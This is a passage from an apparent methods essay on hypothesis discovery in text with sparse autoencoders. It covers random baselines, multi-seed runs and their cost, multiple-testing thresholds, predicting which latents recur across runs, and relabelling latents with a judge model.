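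These results weaken claims about how a model works more than claims about texts. If a latent from a random network reliably picks out reviews that mention refunds, a judge can still confirm that they do. It remains uncertain how much SAE training adds to discovery. Movva and colleagues got fewer significant hypotheses from raw embeddings and principal components than from an SAE, but a partly random SAE would be a harder baseline to beat.

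### Checks for an analyst

Running several seeds is the most direct way to find what one run misses. At January 2025 prices, searching the speeches in Congress with five seeds would cost about $6.50 and take an hour and a half. If 40 hypotheses remained after merging duplicates, instead of 20, the final test would cost about $44 instead of $22, and the Bonferroni threshold would fall from 0.0025 to 0.00125.

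An analyst looking for new hypotheses should test those from all the runs, not just the hypotheses that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more reproducible SAE by keeping only the latents that recurred most often, with little loss in reconstruction. This method would suit a team that wants to reuse the same latents for years, but it could discard the rare concepts that extra runs are meant to find.

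Analysts who use a ready-made SAE usually cannot retrain it to see which latents recur. Lim and colleagues used measurements from a single run to predict which latents would recur, with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how similar a latent's direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often, which was the opposite of what the team expected. Low predicted stability is a reason to examine a latent more closely, but not to reject a hypothesis that the judge has confirmed.

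The analyst should relabel the selected latents using examples from their own texts, then have a judge test the labels on held-out examples. If a latent predicts the outcome but its label does not, it is worth writing a new label before discarding the latent. The new label should be based only on the texts used for the search.

Reading examples is most useful where the latent and the judge disagree. If the latent is active but the judge answers no, the label may be wrong, or the latent may also respond to unrelated words, as with "each". If the judge answers yes but the latent is inactive, a more specific latent may be active on those texts instead. Reading twenty texts of each kind takes a few minutes and can reveal faults that are not visible in an average fidelity score.
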